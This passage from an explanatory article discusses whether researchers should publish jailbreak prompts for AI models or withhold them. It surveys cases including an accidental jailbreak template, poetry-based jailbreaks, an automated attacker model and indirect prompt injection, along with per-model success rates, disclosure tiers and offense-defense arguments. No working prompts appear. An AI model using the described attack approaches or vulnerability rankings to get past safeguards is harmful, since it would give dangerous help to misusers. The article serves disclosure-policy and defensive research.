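# Publishing an AI Prompting Technique Without Its Operational Details: Openness, Misuse and Verification

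## What does it mean to publish a prompting technique without its operational details?

Language models are AI systems that write text in reply to text, and the wording of a request can greatly change the reply. Researchers study these wordings and publish the ones that work. Occasionally, a researcher has a wording that does what the paper claims but suspects that it also weakens the measures that keep the model from giving dangerous help. The researcher must then decide whether to publish only the result, a loose description of the method, or the exact text, knowing that the file can't be recalled once other people have downloaded it.

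### Prompts, safeguards and preprints

A prompt is whatever a user gives a model to steer its output. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting research, distinguishes prompts from prompt templates and prompting techniques. A prompt template is a text with a gap that is filled to make a prompt, such as an instruction to classify a tweet as positive or negative, followed by a space for the tweet. A prompting technique is more abstract, and the report describes it as a "blueprint" for structuring one prompt or a sequence of them. In practice, the term covers any reusable way of wording or structuring the input to change the model's behaviour.

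An author can describe a prompting technique without printing its template or prompt, which makes partial disclosure possible. Partial disclosure means publishing the claim and some of the evidence while withholding the operational details. Those details are whatever a reader would need to run the method: exact prompts, templates, code, transformation steps and settings.

A safeguard is anything a developer adds to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and many add separate filters that check requests before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to get past such safeguards and draw out what the system would normally refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, often as a template into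 which a user can insert any request.

A jailbreak does not have to work every time. Across the eight models that Maple and colleagues tested, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain harmful requests to 18.65% for the same requests in jailbreak form. Measuring whether a particular prompt weakens safeguards therefore requires sending a model the same harmful requests with and without the prompt, which a researcher who only suspects a problem has usually not done.

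A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before or without peer review. On arXiv, the server where much AI research first appears, authors can delete a submission until the server announces it. After that, complete removal is impossible, according to the help page *Withdrawing an article*. A withdrawal adds a new version with a reason and no full text, and the earlier versions stay open to download. For the biology server bioRxiv, *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) allows removal only in extraordinary circumstances. Staff at the Open Science Framework, a general repository, take down the content of a withdrawn paper and leave the title, the authors and sometimes a reason, according to *Withdrawing a Preprint*, but anyone who saved a copy still has it.

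An arXiv author can replace a paper with a fuller version at any time, and the server dates every submission. arXiv's page *Submission Version Availability* lists verifying intellectual priority among the uses of archived versions. A researcher can therefore establish the date of a discovery with a paper that omits the prompt, and add the prompt later if the reasons for omitting it no longer apply. But an author who has published the prompt can't go back to withholding it, which is why Maple and colleagues treated every disclosure decision in their own release as irreversible.

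### Why a prompt is unlike most research material

In much of science, reading about a method is not enough to use it. Someone who reads how a laboratory grew a virus still needs the virus, the equipment and the skill. Similar obstacles used to make published machine learning methods harder to misuse. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) gives the example of Face2Face, a method for changing a person's facial expressions in video as it plays. Three years after it appeared, nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product, and its inventors had not shared their code. Ovadya and Whittlestone thought the lack of such a product made harmful use vastly less likely.

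A published prompt needs almost no further work before someone can use it, because another company has already trained the model and runs it as a service. The text is the only missing part. Asking the model to reason step by step before it answers is a well-known and harmless example, and anyone who has read this sentence can now use it. If an author only describes a longer, more intricate prompt, readers still have to reconstruct some of it. Once the full text is in an appendix, though, anyone can copy it in seconds, for free, without understanding why it works.

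The same property makes the operational details unusually easy to remove cleanly. An author can cut a few hundred words and leave every table and graph in place. The paper still looks complete, although it lacks the text a sceptical reader would most want to try.

### Three kinds of paper

What an author loses by cutting those words depends on what the paper was for.

Some papers set out to find a jailbreak and report its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which a grader counts the model's answer as compliant. The prompt is evidence for a claim about the model's safeguards, and most of that claim still stands if the prompt stays private. Readers who defend models still learn that a weakness exists and roughly how large it is. The author also knows from the start that they will have to decide whether to release the prompt.

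In other cases the problem comes from a tool. Suppose a team builds a generator that writes sample records of AI misbehaviour, so that a monitoring system can learn to recognise them. The generator's instructions have to get a model to misbehave on purpose, and someone may notice that, with small changes, they would get it to produce other things too. The team had not planned for a disclosure problem and may discover it only in the last week before release, when it may have already promised the code to users. Withholding the code would deprive honest users, who have no interest in jailbreaks, of a useful tool.

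The most awkward case is a paper that claims some other benefit, such as better reasoning or a steadier change in the model's behaviour, but whose author suspects the same prompt might also help people misuse the model. The suspicion is plausible. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a "conflation problem", in which many of a research field's ordinary goals are open to direct misuse once achieved. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully could also make it follow harmful instructions more faithfully. But the author may not have tested this, in which case the paper has evidence only for the benefit.

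Withholding details also sacrifices the most in this case, because the prompt is the contribution. A paper that reports that a certain wording improves reasoning, but omits the wording, gives readers very little to use. Readers also have grounds for doubt, since an untested safety concern is a convenient excuse for withholding a result that might not hold up, and even a sincere author can appear to be hiding a weak finding. Full publication, however, would give the prompt to many people who want the benefit and have no reason to watch for the harm.

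### Levels of disclosure

There are several levels of disclosure between silence and full release. The table lists them from least to most, and each level normally includes those above it.

| What the author makes public | What a reader gains | What a misuser gains |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the effect | A reason to investigate | The knowledge that a search can succeed |
| Results by model | A comparison between models, and a warning to the developers of weak ones | A guide to the easiest targets |
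| General category of technique | A link to earlier research and known defences | A smaller field to search |
| Named components | Some idea of why the method works | A parts list without assembly instructions |
| Sanitised example, with the harmful or working parts removed | A view of the prompt's general shape | A pattern to complete, easy or hard depending on the cuts |
| Full prompt | The means to repeat the test exactly | A working tool that demands no skill |
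| Code that generates prompts | The means to test many variants and new models | Fresh variants after developers block the old ones |

The last column covers uplift, meaning how much more a misuser can do with the published material than with what was already available. Much of the vocabulary for this comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) distinguishes the dangers of releasing specific data, such as a blueprint, spreading a general idea, and drawing attention to something already public. It also notes that merely showing something is possible can make an imitator more likely to try and to succeed. By that reasoning, even the top row of the table carries some risk. Ovadya and Whittlestone add that detailed information helps people with some technical ability, while a ready-made product helps those with hardly any, including people who would do harm only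 if it were easy. Most technologies take a good deal of work to get from blueprint to product, but a full prompt is both, so the step from sanitised example to full prompt adds more uplift than any other in the table.

Maple and colleagues set their main limit on publication at the same step. They say an evaluator may publish information such as aggregate results, system versions, broad attack categories, scoring methods and sanitised examples, but should keep exact prompts, reusable templates, transformation procedures, detailed configurations and automation code private.

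Yet their practice shows that the table is not strictly ordered by danger. They do not reveal which attacks they used within each category, although that level sits above the sanitised example. They are also guarded about results, which sit near the top. For weapons capable of indiscriminate killing, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than figures pooled across all the models, because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and a lack of specialised knowledge is what holds attackers back. Results showing which model fails most often on such requests could save a misuser a good deal of time, even without any prompts. How much a level gives away depends on the subject of the requests as well as the amount of text.

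An author also chooses when to publish and to whom. Ovadya and Whittlestone treat these as separate dimensions of release. An author can set a date for releasing the remaining material, wait for an outside event such as someone else discovering the same method, or use controlled access, giving the material only to people who ask and pass a check. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of jailbreaks in commercial models, combines controlled access with partial disclosure. It names general categories of approach but omits the exact prompts, which other researchers may request from the author. The public and those researchers can therefore see different amounts of detail, so describing the paper as "open" or "closed" would leave out most of what its author decided.

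### Why independence changes the choice

An independent researcher works without a laboratory, university or company that decides on the work's release and takes responsibility for it. The levels of disclosure are the same for everyone, but at an institution other people take part in the decision.

One of them is a reviewer, which a person working alone has to find by asking favours. Maple and colleagues circulated their preliminary results and disclosure plan to members of a working group and to outside experts, and child safety specialists examined the part that concerned their field. The contrast with working alone shouldn't be overstated, because university review boards exist to protect the human subjects of experiments and may never see a study that involves only a person typing to a model. Still, a researcher at a university or company can usually ask a colleague for a second opinion.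 Ovadya and Whittlestone wanted funding for expert assessment so that the burden would not fall on individual researchers, who may lack the knowledge to judge a hazard. Someone who is good at writing prompts has no special reason to know how much a given answer would help a person who wanted to make a weapon.

Legal advice is even harder to get. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, point out that probing a model for harmful output violates developers' usage policies, and that developers' protections for security researchers may not clearly cover jailbreaks. Someone writing a paper about a prompt for better reasoning has a responsibility to find out whether it weakens safeguards, but the test may break the terms on which they have access to the model. A large organisation can ask a lawyer or negotiate permission, while an individual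 may decide that it is safer not to find out, and then guess whether to publish. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, call for better protection of outside researchers, on behalf of a group of 34 authors from law, security, machine learning and other fields.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that they have needed personal contacts at AI companies to get findings to the right team, and most researchers have no such contacts. Independent researchers start from a worse position, but even an established organization has limited influence. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several leading developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper say that the companies listen to it but dispute how serious its findings are and decide alone when to fix them.

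Readers may give an established laboratory that withholds a prompt the benefit of the doubt because of its record. An unknown author has little besides the paper to support the claim. Publishing the prompt would let readers check it and would probably bring the author attention. If the author withholds the prompt, readers have to trust a stranger who claims to have found something powerful but cannot show it, and cranks make the same claim. Bostrom notes that serious people avoid certain subjects because they attract cranks and the association is damaging. He also warns that visible concealment can make an adversary think the hidden thing is valuable. An author who writes that a prompt is too dangerous to print may therefore lose credibility with careful readers and attract the people the omission was meant to keep out, whether or not the prompt works.

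## What have researchers released, and what have they held back?

Rich Barton-Cooper, who wrote the article on jailbreak disclosure with Gleave, found a jailbreak by accident. In August 2025 he was at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, working on monitors to detect misbehaving AI agents. To train the monitors, he built a pipeline in which one model wrote records of agents behaving badly and another judged whether the records were realistic. He planned to release the code. On 9 September he began to wonder how a bad actor could use his instructions for the record-writing model, and he tested them that afternoon. After two or three hours of changes he had a template that worked reliably on one model, and about three days of testing showed that it worked on three of the four leading models he tried. He published his findings in 2026 but withheld the template.

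Other authors set out to study attacks. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, report that many models answer harmful requests rewritten as verse. Harry Owiredu-Ashley, an independent researcher, built *ADVERSA* to test how well commercial models withstand up to ten rounds of attack. Shaw (2026), also an independent researcher, covers the related problem of indirect prompt injection in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*. In these attacks, an attacker hides instructions in an email or file that an AI agent reads while working for someone else.

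Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, is known for publishing what he finds, but in July 2026 he announced a technique without releasing it. By contrast, Patrick Chao, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues launched the JailbreakBench benchmark in 2024 and required anyone who submitted an attack to make the prompts public.

| Case | Made public | Held back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
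| Barton-Cooper | Results for 23 models, families of technique, effects of six numbered components | The template and how its parts fit together | The parts are already public, and the template is the main hazard |
| *ADVERSA* | Results for three models, kinds of framing that worked; the paper also announces release of the attacking model and code | Prompts that succeeded, two of five test objectives | Exact wording would help misusers more than it would help research |
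| Bisconti and colleagues | Results for 25 models, the general technique, one harmless poem | Twenty poems and the text of the instruction for converting requests into verse | "To maintain safety" |
| Pliny the Liberator | The existence of a technique | The technique | Worry about bans on models |
| Shaw | Test software, methods, overall results | Full attack suites and results for each scenario, until the archival version | Others could repurpose the attacks |
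| JailbreakBench | The prompts behind each submission | No prompts | Other researchers need them to reproduce results |

### Results by model

Barton-Cooper published the most detailed results. He sent 179 requests from ClearHarm, a test set about weapons and cyberattacks, to 23 models from seven providers, both as plain requests and inside the template. The template succeeded 84 to 100% of the time on the nine most vulnerable models, but it never drew a fully compliant answer from three recent Anthropic models. He broke down each model's results by type of harm and listed his exact settings. He also recorded how often each provider's service returned an empty answer, which suggests that a filter outside the model had intervened. One provider's filter blocked 30 to 41% of the plain requests but none of those inside the template.

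Maple and colleagues would have pooled the models' figures on the most dangerous weapons. Barton-Cooper wanted the public to know which developers were doing badly and thought publicity would push them to improve, but he accepted that it would also point attackers to the easier models. Some developers had fixed the weakness after he reported it, while others kept releasing new models without fixing it. The case for naming models is stronger here than usual because pooled figures would have hidden that difference. An attacker who knows which models are easier still needs a working template, although Barton-Cooper's is not the only one.

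The poetry preprint reveals less, whether or not that was intended. Bisconti and colleagues give a success rate for each model and a separate rate for each subject, but no table combines the two, so a reader can't look up which model was most likely to help with a nuclear weapon. One model, however, gave an unsafe answer to all 20 handwritten poems, eight of which concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards, so its overall score reveals its score on each subject.

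Press reports differ on how many models the team tested. The Indian Express reported 31 without giving a source for the figure. The preprint names 25 models from nine providers.

Barton-Cooper also went further by printing the openings of some harmful answers, with quantities and procedures removed. He had a biologist at SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, review some of the answers that two developers' models gave to biological requests. The biologist found that the technical instructions were sometimes incomplete or wrong, but the models had given extensive, usable detail on topics with a high risk of misuse. That review gives readers some reason to take the scores seriously without seeing the template.

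### Describing a method without giving it away

Barton-Cooper names four families of technique that went into his template and cites earlier papers on each. He doesn't explain how he used or combined them, and he marks the places where he has cut something. He also ran ablations, which remove one part of a prompt at a time to see how much it mattered, but he identifies the parts by number instead of name. Removing component 1 lowered the success rate by 98 percentage points on one model and by 49 on another. Removing component 6 made no difference, which surprised him. There are six numbered components and only four named families, so a reader can't easily match them.

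The numbering hides which component mattered most. If Barton-Cooper had disclosed that, an attacker would know what to keep and what to drop, and a developer would know what to train against. The public version is therefore of limited help to defenders, and he relied on private reports to give them the rest.

He defended printing as much as he did mainly by arguing that none of the techniques is new. He also had a precedent in FAR.AI, Gleave's organisation, which had published results for attacks that combined known parts. He was still very unsure how much detail was safe and worried that someone might rebuild a similar attack from what he had written. He thought that leaving this decision to an independent researcher showed a gap in jailbreak reporting, and he would have preferred a central body to coordinate disclosure for the researcher.

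The worry has some basis even though every ingredient was already in the literature, because Barton-Cooper found that old techniques still work when someone combines them. A reader who knows this and has a list of the ingredients has less to search through, though it is hard to say how much less. Pliny independently arrived at a jailbreak that rests on a similar idea, so people can evidently find such techniques without Barton-Cooper's help.

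Bisconti and colleagues' preprint names its technique, poetry, in the title, and the name reveals most of the method. They wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each carrying a harmful request, and printed none of them. Instead, they printed a short poem about baking a cake, which has the same structure and a harmless subject. Their only explanation for withholding the originals is a phrase about maintaining safety.

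The authors told WIRED, in a report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, that the verse is too dangerous to share. They said they were being cautious because the method is "probably easier than one might think". Matteo Prandi, one of the authors, told The Verge that the poems were something "that almost everybody can do", according to Futurism. If that's true, keeping the poems private can't achieve very much, because anyone who has read the paper's title knows what to try.

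A better defence of withholding the finished poems is that they would save a misuser some trial and error. They succeeded 62% of the time on average. The team also had a model convert 1,200 requests from an MLCommons benchmark into verse, and those succeeded 43% of the time, against 8% for the same requests in prose. The handwritten poems may have done better because they contain some skill worth protecting, or because the two sets cover different requests.

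Withholding the model's instruction for the conversion is probably more valuable than withholding the handwritten poems. Each poem serves one harmful purpose, while the instruction worked on a whole benchmark without being adjusted for individual requests. The authors describe the instruction in prose but don't print its text.

### Releasing the tool and withholding the prompts

Owiredu-Ashley, by contrast, withholds the prompts that worked but announces the release of the system that wrote them, which he calls his paper's primary scientific contribution. He argues that the prompts' exact wording would help people misuse models without a matching benefit to research. The system includes a model he trained to write attacks, because ordinary models tend to refuse. In his early trials, GPT-4 refused about 85% of such requests. The trained model writes a prompt, reads the target's answer and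 tries again. In 15 conversations with three commercial models, it produced four jailbreaks, three of them in the first round. The sample is too small to rank the models, but it suggests that the tool can work quickly.

Owiredu-Ashley withheld a few passages of at most 512 tokens (roughly 400 words) each. Anyone with the attacking model could produce more.

Leaving out the prompts still keeps them from some people. Owiredu-Ashley ran the attacking model on four high-end graphics processors, while copying a prompt requires no such hardware. That difference matters for the people Ovadya and Whittlestone describe, who would do harm only if it were easy. The attacking model was also unreliable. It refused to write an attack three times, and in longer trial conversations it lost track of its objective and started thanking the target for its insights. Defenders benefit more from a tool that can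 test future models than from a few prompts that may soon stop working. The choice therefore makes sense if the main worry is casual copying, but it offers much less protection against a group with some money and technical skill.

The paper doesn't make clear exactly what he released. He lists the conversation logs among the released materials and says they contain the attacker's prompt and the target's answer for every round. But in the ethics section he writes that the successful prompts are not in the repository, and that he kept the generated content in secured logs and shared it with no one else. Both accounts can be true only if he edited the logs before release, and he doesn't mention doing so.

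Withholding the answers matters as much as withholding the prompts. On his five-point scale, the top score means complete, directly usable content, and three of the four jailbreaks received it from every judge. Readers of a log with only the prompt removed would get the harmful material without having to jailbreak anything.

He also withheld the descriptions of two of his five test objectives, one about malicious code and one about privacy. All four successful jailbreaks came from the three objectives he describes, so readers can't see the two that failed. Those two may involve more sensitive subjects, but he doesn't explain why he withheld them, and he took his objectives from benchmarks that were already public.

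Owiredu-Ashley told no developer before publishing, because the kinds of framing that worked were widely known and he saw no new technical vulnerability. Barton-Cooper could say the same of his own techniques but reported them anyway. Owiredu-Ashley's choice not to tell developers is hard to reconcile with his choice to withhold the exact wording. If the wording is worth hiding because it still works, a developer would presumably want to see it for the same reason.

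Shaw also releases software and withholds attacks, but people who download the software can't use it to regenerate the withheld attacks, because it doesn't write new ones. It places existing attacks in a simulated workplace, runs an agent there and scores what happens.

### Waiting and asking

Shaw is the only one of these authors to tie the release of the missing material to an event, the publication of the paper's final version of record. Until then, the full attack suites and the results for each scenario stay private. Shaw says that others could repurpose an attack suite, and that a staged release avoids "premature exposure" while keeping the work reproducible.

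The delay is a little uncomfortable given the paper's subject. Shaw audited an earlier benchmark and found that its scorer counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if it was only doing the user's task. When Shaw rescored a set of recorded runs by what the agent had done with the tool, the success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. The earlier benchmark kept only overall percentages, so nobody could have spotted such errors from its reports. Shaw's software saves a full record of every run to prevent this, but for now readers have to take the new results largely on trust as well.

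An embargo usually gives a developer time to fix something. Shaw doesn't mention any developer using the time that way, and argues that the weakness comes from agents reading instructions and data as one stream of text, which nobody is likely to patch by publication day. Still, the delay probably does little damage, because anyone can check the figures once the material is out. But the promise to release it has no date.

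The attacks also look less dangerous than the other withheld material. They run against simulated mailboxes and databases with invented records, and they rarely worked. Without any added defence, one of the 43 attacks succeeded against the strongest model Shaw tested, and none succeeded against a small open model. Shaw warns that cruder attacks, or attacks tailored to a particular defence, might do better.

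Barton-Cooper and Owiredu-Ashley set no release date and instead accept requests. Barton-Cooper's request form asks for a name, an organisation and an intended use, and he offers the unredacted version only to AI safety institutes and affected laboratories. A university group or another independent researcher who wanted to check his figures would not qualify.

Bisconti and colleagues' preprint gives no procedure for requesting the poems. Owiredu-Ashley is more willing to share, but his checks seem stricter for the less dangerous material. He offers summaries of the two hidden objectives, which produced no jailbreaks, only to verified AI safety researchers, but mentions no check on researchers who ask for the prompts that worked.

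### Fear of losing access to a model

Pliny's worry about bans is easier to understand given his dispute with Anthropic the month before his announcement. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 after what it described as extensive internal and external testing, according to SecurityWeek. Pliny soon claimed to have bypassed the safeguards, and he published what he said were the model's internal instructions. Anthropic replied that his examples did not prove a real jailbreak, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

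On 12 June Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and its more restricted sister model, Mythos 5, citing a US government export-control directive. A blog post by the security vendor 0DIN, *one jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, attributes the shutdown to the attention that Pliny's jailbreak attracted. But Willison (2026), in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, reports that the security expert Kate Moussouris traces the order to other researchers' tests of how the model handled insecure code. 0DIN's account calls for some caution, because the company promotes the view that systematic testing matters more than one famous exploit. Whichever account is right, by July Pliny had grounds to think that publicity about a jailbreak could lead to everyone losing access to a model.

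Worry about a ban is a different kind of reason from the others in the table. Barton-Cooper and Owiredu-Ashley held prompts back so that strangers would not use them to get dangerous help. A ban would also hurt people who had never wanted a jailbreak, including those who use the model to defend computer systems. A jailbreaker who worries about a ban has reason to stay quiet even about a technique that would do little harm no matter who used it.

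The Indian Express reports that some people also keep new jailbreaks secret for a more selfish reason, which is to use them before companies close the loophole. Nothing suggests that this was Pliny's motive, but outsiders can't tell why someone withheld a technique just from the fact that they did. Pliny at least has a record of publishing working jailbreaks.

### Open prompts as a condition of entry

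When Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues launched JailbreakBench, they complained that other researchers could not reproduce many published attacks, partly because the authors had withheld the prompts. They therefore required each submission to include open artifacts, the prompts that the attack produced, so that anyone could rerun them, compare them with other attacks or test a new defence against them.

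Under that rule, Barton-Cooper's template and the Italian team's poems would have to be made public to enter. The rule especially appeals to independent researchers, whom readers may not know. It also lets a developer who has never answered the author's emails download the prompts and start on a fix.

The harm openness can do depends on what a model can do once someone gets past its safeguards, and that has changed since 2024. The Indian Express reports growing alarm among researchers about weak safeguards as models get better at finding security holes. A rule that did little harm when a successful jailbreak mostly produced clumsy or widely available advice could do much more when the same prompt gives someone capable help with a cyberattack.

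Some researchers who release less of their own work still depend on this kind of openness. Owiredu-Ashley, who had no institutional funding, trained his attacking model partly on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful behaviours, along with material from two other public benchmarks.

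## Does withholding the prompts prevent misuse?

Withholding the prompts prevents harm only if someone would have misused the full paper and can't do the same with the redacted one. Both versions reveal that the technique exists, and usually which family it belongs to, so redaction can't prevent harm that follows from those facts alone. The harm it can prevent may be much less than all the harm a jailbreak could do.

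### Five steps from paper to harm

A misuser has to get through five steps:

1. Notice the paper, or hear about it from someone who has.
2. Reconstruct a working prompt. With the full paper, this means copying it.
3. Apply the prompt to a model on which it still works, before the developer bans the account.
4. Obtain usable output, meaning an answer that is correct, complete and better than anything an ordinary search would turn up.
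5. Act on the answer, which may take money, materials, accomplices and nerve.

Withholding the prompt mainly makes the second step harder. It also makes the third a little harder, because someone still testing half-working prompts sends the developer a string of suspicious requests. The Indian Express reports that AI companies monitor for suspicious behaviour and ban accounts. Once someone has rebuilt the prompt, the fourth and fifth steps are no harder than if they had copied it.

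Withholding the prompts can stop most people who would misuse a jailbreak and still prevent only a minority of the harm, because people who can't rebuild a prompt are probably worse at the later steps too. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people with bad intentions read a redacted paper and 50 of them can rebuild the prompt. Withholding stops the other 950. If 30 of the 50 could use the answers to commit a crime, but only 10 of the 950 could, withholding prevents 10 crimes out of 40.

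As models improve, they can do more of the work that follows the prompt, so a misuser needs less skill. Withholding the prompt is therefore most useful when it is hard to rebuild and the model is very capable.

### The case for holding the prompt back

A finished template lets a misuser work faster and with less skill, and there is some reason to think that criminals would use one. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied what people on cybercrime forums wrote about AI between November 2022 and July 2026. They describe a trade that relies on old scripts, website templates and exploits, which people sell or share. New kinds of attack rarely come from the forums and mostly come from academic researchers, security companies and governments. If the same is true of jailbreaks, misusers get some of them from research papers, and an author who withholds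 a template reduces the supply.

A prompt also spreads without its author's help. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreak prompts shared online, found that they usually appeared first on Reddit or the chat platform Discord and reached dedicated websites an average of 23 days later. Some websites then packaged prompts with a model and offered them as a service, so customers could use a jailbreak without seeing it. Hughes and colleagues cite work by Lin and colleagues, who examined 212 jailbreaking services in 2023 and found only eight systems behind them. One good template could reach the customers of many such services at once, and the author who published it could not recall it.

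The developer of an open-weight model can't repair every copy, because the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are public and anyone can run it. The developer can release a safer version, but a template that works on an existing copy will keep working for as long as someone keeps that copy. By contrast, a company that runs a model on its own computers can change the model or its filters for every user on the same day.

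Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A prompt is what he calls a data hazard, because the danger lies in the specific details. With an idea hazard, the general idea is dangerous even without the details. His example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard can arise from drawing attention to ideas that are already public. Adversaries must search through countless ways to do harm to find the best one, and a discussion that concentrates on the greatest weaknesses narrows their search.

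Cutting the prompt removes a data hazard but leaves the idea and attention hazards, and readers still learn that the method works. For the poetry jailbreak, most of the risk may remain because the title gives away the idea. For a template with six interlocking parts, like Barton-Cooper's, the details probably account for more of the risk. If an author takes idea hazards seriously, they are also a reason not to publish the redacted paper. However, Bostrom catalogued these hazards without trying to measure how common or serious they are, so his essay can't show how much a particular redaction achieves.

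### The case for release

Many jailbreaks recombine techniques that anyone can look up. If a capable misuser could assemble the same jailbreak in a few days, withholding the prompts delays that person only briefly but greatly hinders honest readers. Developers need the prompts, or something close to them, to train a model to refuse them. So do outside researchers who design filters or run their own open-weight models. An author can share the prompts privately with a few companies, but not with everyone who needs to defend a system.

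Researchers often defend publishing a risky paper by saying that it adds little to the existing literature, or that somebody else will publish the same thing soon. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, think authors should leave both considerations out and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This objection has force, since a hundred authors could each truthfully call their own contribution small and together build a convenient library of attacks. But it goes too far when the exact prompt is already on a public website, because withholding it then prevents nothing, whatever rule the field adopts.

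Misusers also have other ways to get help, so withholding one template may not hinder them. The Indian Express reports that people can now strip the safeguards from an open-weight model with very little effort. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the newspaper that this was very complicated a year earlier, but "now you can just do it from your phone." *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested what various models would tell a would-be criminal. The most useful answers came from two open-weight models retrained to remove their safeguards. Questions that looked innocent also drew more help than basic jailbreaks did.

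However, the alternatives are in some ways worse than a jailbroken leading model. Hughes and colleagues report that forum users described offline models to each other as slow, demanding to run and much less useful. The argument from alternatives is therefore strongest for harms that an ordinary open-weight model can already help with, and weakest for those that only the best models can help with.

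Secrecy can also hurt people who rely on a vulnerable model. A company choosing a model to answer customers' questions would want to know that a known trick defeats one candidate nine times out of ten. This is a good reason to publish results for each model, which an author can do without printing the prompt. It is a reason to print the prompt only if the developer denies the result and nobody else can check it.

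### Kerckhoffs's principle and full disclosure

People who favour release often appeal to a principle that computer security inherited from military cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, provided that the key stays secret. Enemies do capture equipment and bribe clerks, and an army can replace a key far more easily than it can replace a cipher. Engineers now consider it bad design to rely on an attacker's ignorance of how a system works, a practice they call "security through obscurity".

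In the 1990s, researchers who were tired of software companies ignoring their private reports of security flaws began posting complete details on public mailing lists, a practice known as full disclosure. They reasoned that attackers might already know about a flaw, that public embarrassment would push the company to fix it, and that informed users could at least switch the product off.

The safeguards on language models are badly designed by Kerckhoffs's standard. A safeguard that works only while nobody knows the right wording relies on obscurity, and there is no key to change when the wording gets out. But his principle is advice to designers to build systems that can survive publication, and it doesn't imply that an outsider who finds a badly built system should publish the way in. Publication does no harm to a cipher that meets the standard, but for a system that fails it, the harm depends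 on what people can do next.

How easily a weakness can be fixed after publication varies a lot. Shevlane and Dafoe describe the case of Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher who in 2003 published a weakness in the master-key systems of offices, hotels and apartment buildings. He acknowledged that no simple measure short of giving up master keys would fully solve the problem. The locks would have had to be changed building by building, all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the customs of computer security, where a company can often send out a fix within weeks, but locks can't be updated that way.

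Jailbreaks are harder to fix than most software flaws but easier to fix than flawed locks. A company can quickly block a particular wording, but its researchers may not know how to remove the underlying weakness, and another wording may work just as well. A company may also have a reason to leave a weakness open. Researchers at the security firm LayerX reported a way past Claude's safeguards on computer attacks, and The Indian Express found that it still worked weeks later. Closing it might have stopped companies from testing their own networks. Public pressure can get a lazy company to act, but it is less likely to work when the fix would take something away from legitimate users. Full disclosure in such a case gives attackers a working method, while defenders mainly get a warning they could have had without the prompt.

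### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe ask a set of questions about attackers and defenders rather than presuming for or against openness. Two of the questions are whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge without the publication, and whether they can understand and use it. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", where they have enough ability to apply the knowledge but not enough to discover it themselves.

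The form of a publication affects who can misuse a technique because of it. A new scientific insight mostly helps experts who nearly had it already, while software helps people who couldn't have written it. A complete prompt takes almost no ability to apply, so it helps even people with no technical skill. Withholding the prompt excludes those people, but the publication still helps anyone who wouldn't have thought of the method but can work out the missing details.

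To assess how much publication helps defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders would have learned of the problem anyway, how many more people will work on it after publication, whether a good fix exists, and how hard it is to get the fix to everyone who needs it. By these criteria, publishing software flaws tends to help defenders, because patches are usually quick to write, solve the problem completely, and often install automatically. Publishing blueprints for a uranium centrifuge does little for defenders, because the blueprints don't help anyone build better bunkers.

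Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason was that misuse of AI often exploits social habits. Criminals had used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone, and nobody can patch people's tendency to trust a familiar voice. A jailbreak differs because the immediate weakness is in a product. Their questions still apply, but the answers depend on who controls the model.

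| Question | Ordinary software flaw | Jailbreak of a model its developer runs | Jailbreak of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a good fix exist? | Usually, within weeks | Often only a partial one, since variants may survive | Only in a later version |
| Can the fix reach everyone? | Often automatically | Yes, as soon as the developer makes it | No, since old copies keep working |
| Who can work on defences? | The vendor, and often outside programmers | Mainly the developer, who alone can change the model | Anyone, but misusers can ignore the result |
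| Could attackers manage without the prompt? | Often | Depends on how hard it is to rebuild | Often, by removing the safeguards altogether |

When a company runs its own model, it is the most important defender, and an author can send it the prompt privately. Publishing the prompt then helps attackers more than defenders, unless the company ignores the report. A published template for an open-weight model works indefinitely, but the users of these models have the least need for one because they can remove the safeguards instead. A published template is probably most harmful when it was written for an open-weight model but also works on leading commercial models.

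Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately counted only the effects on security. That seriously limits how well their analysis applies to a prompt whose author mainly wants to improve a model's reasoning. Such a prompt could do badly on every row of the table and still be worth publishing for its other benefits, as they accept.

### How easily people rediscover a method

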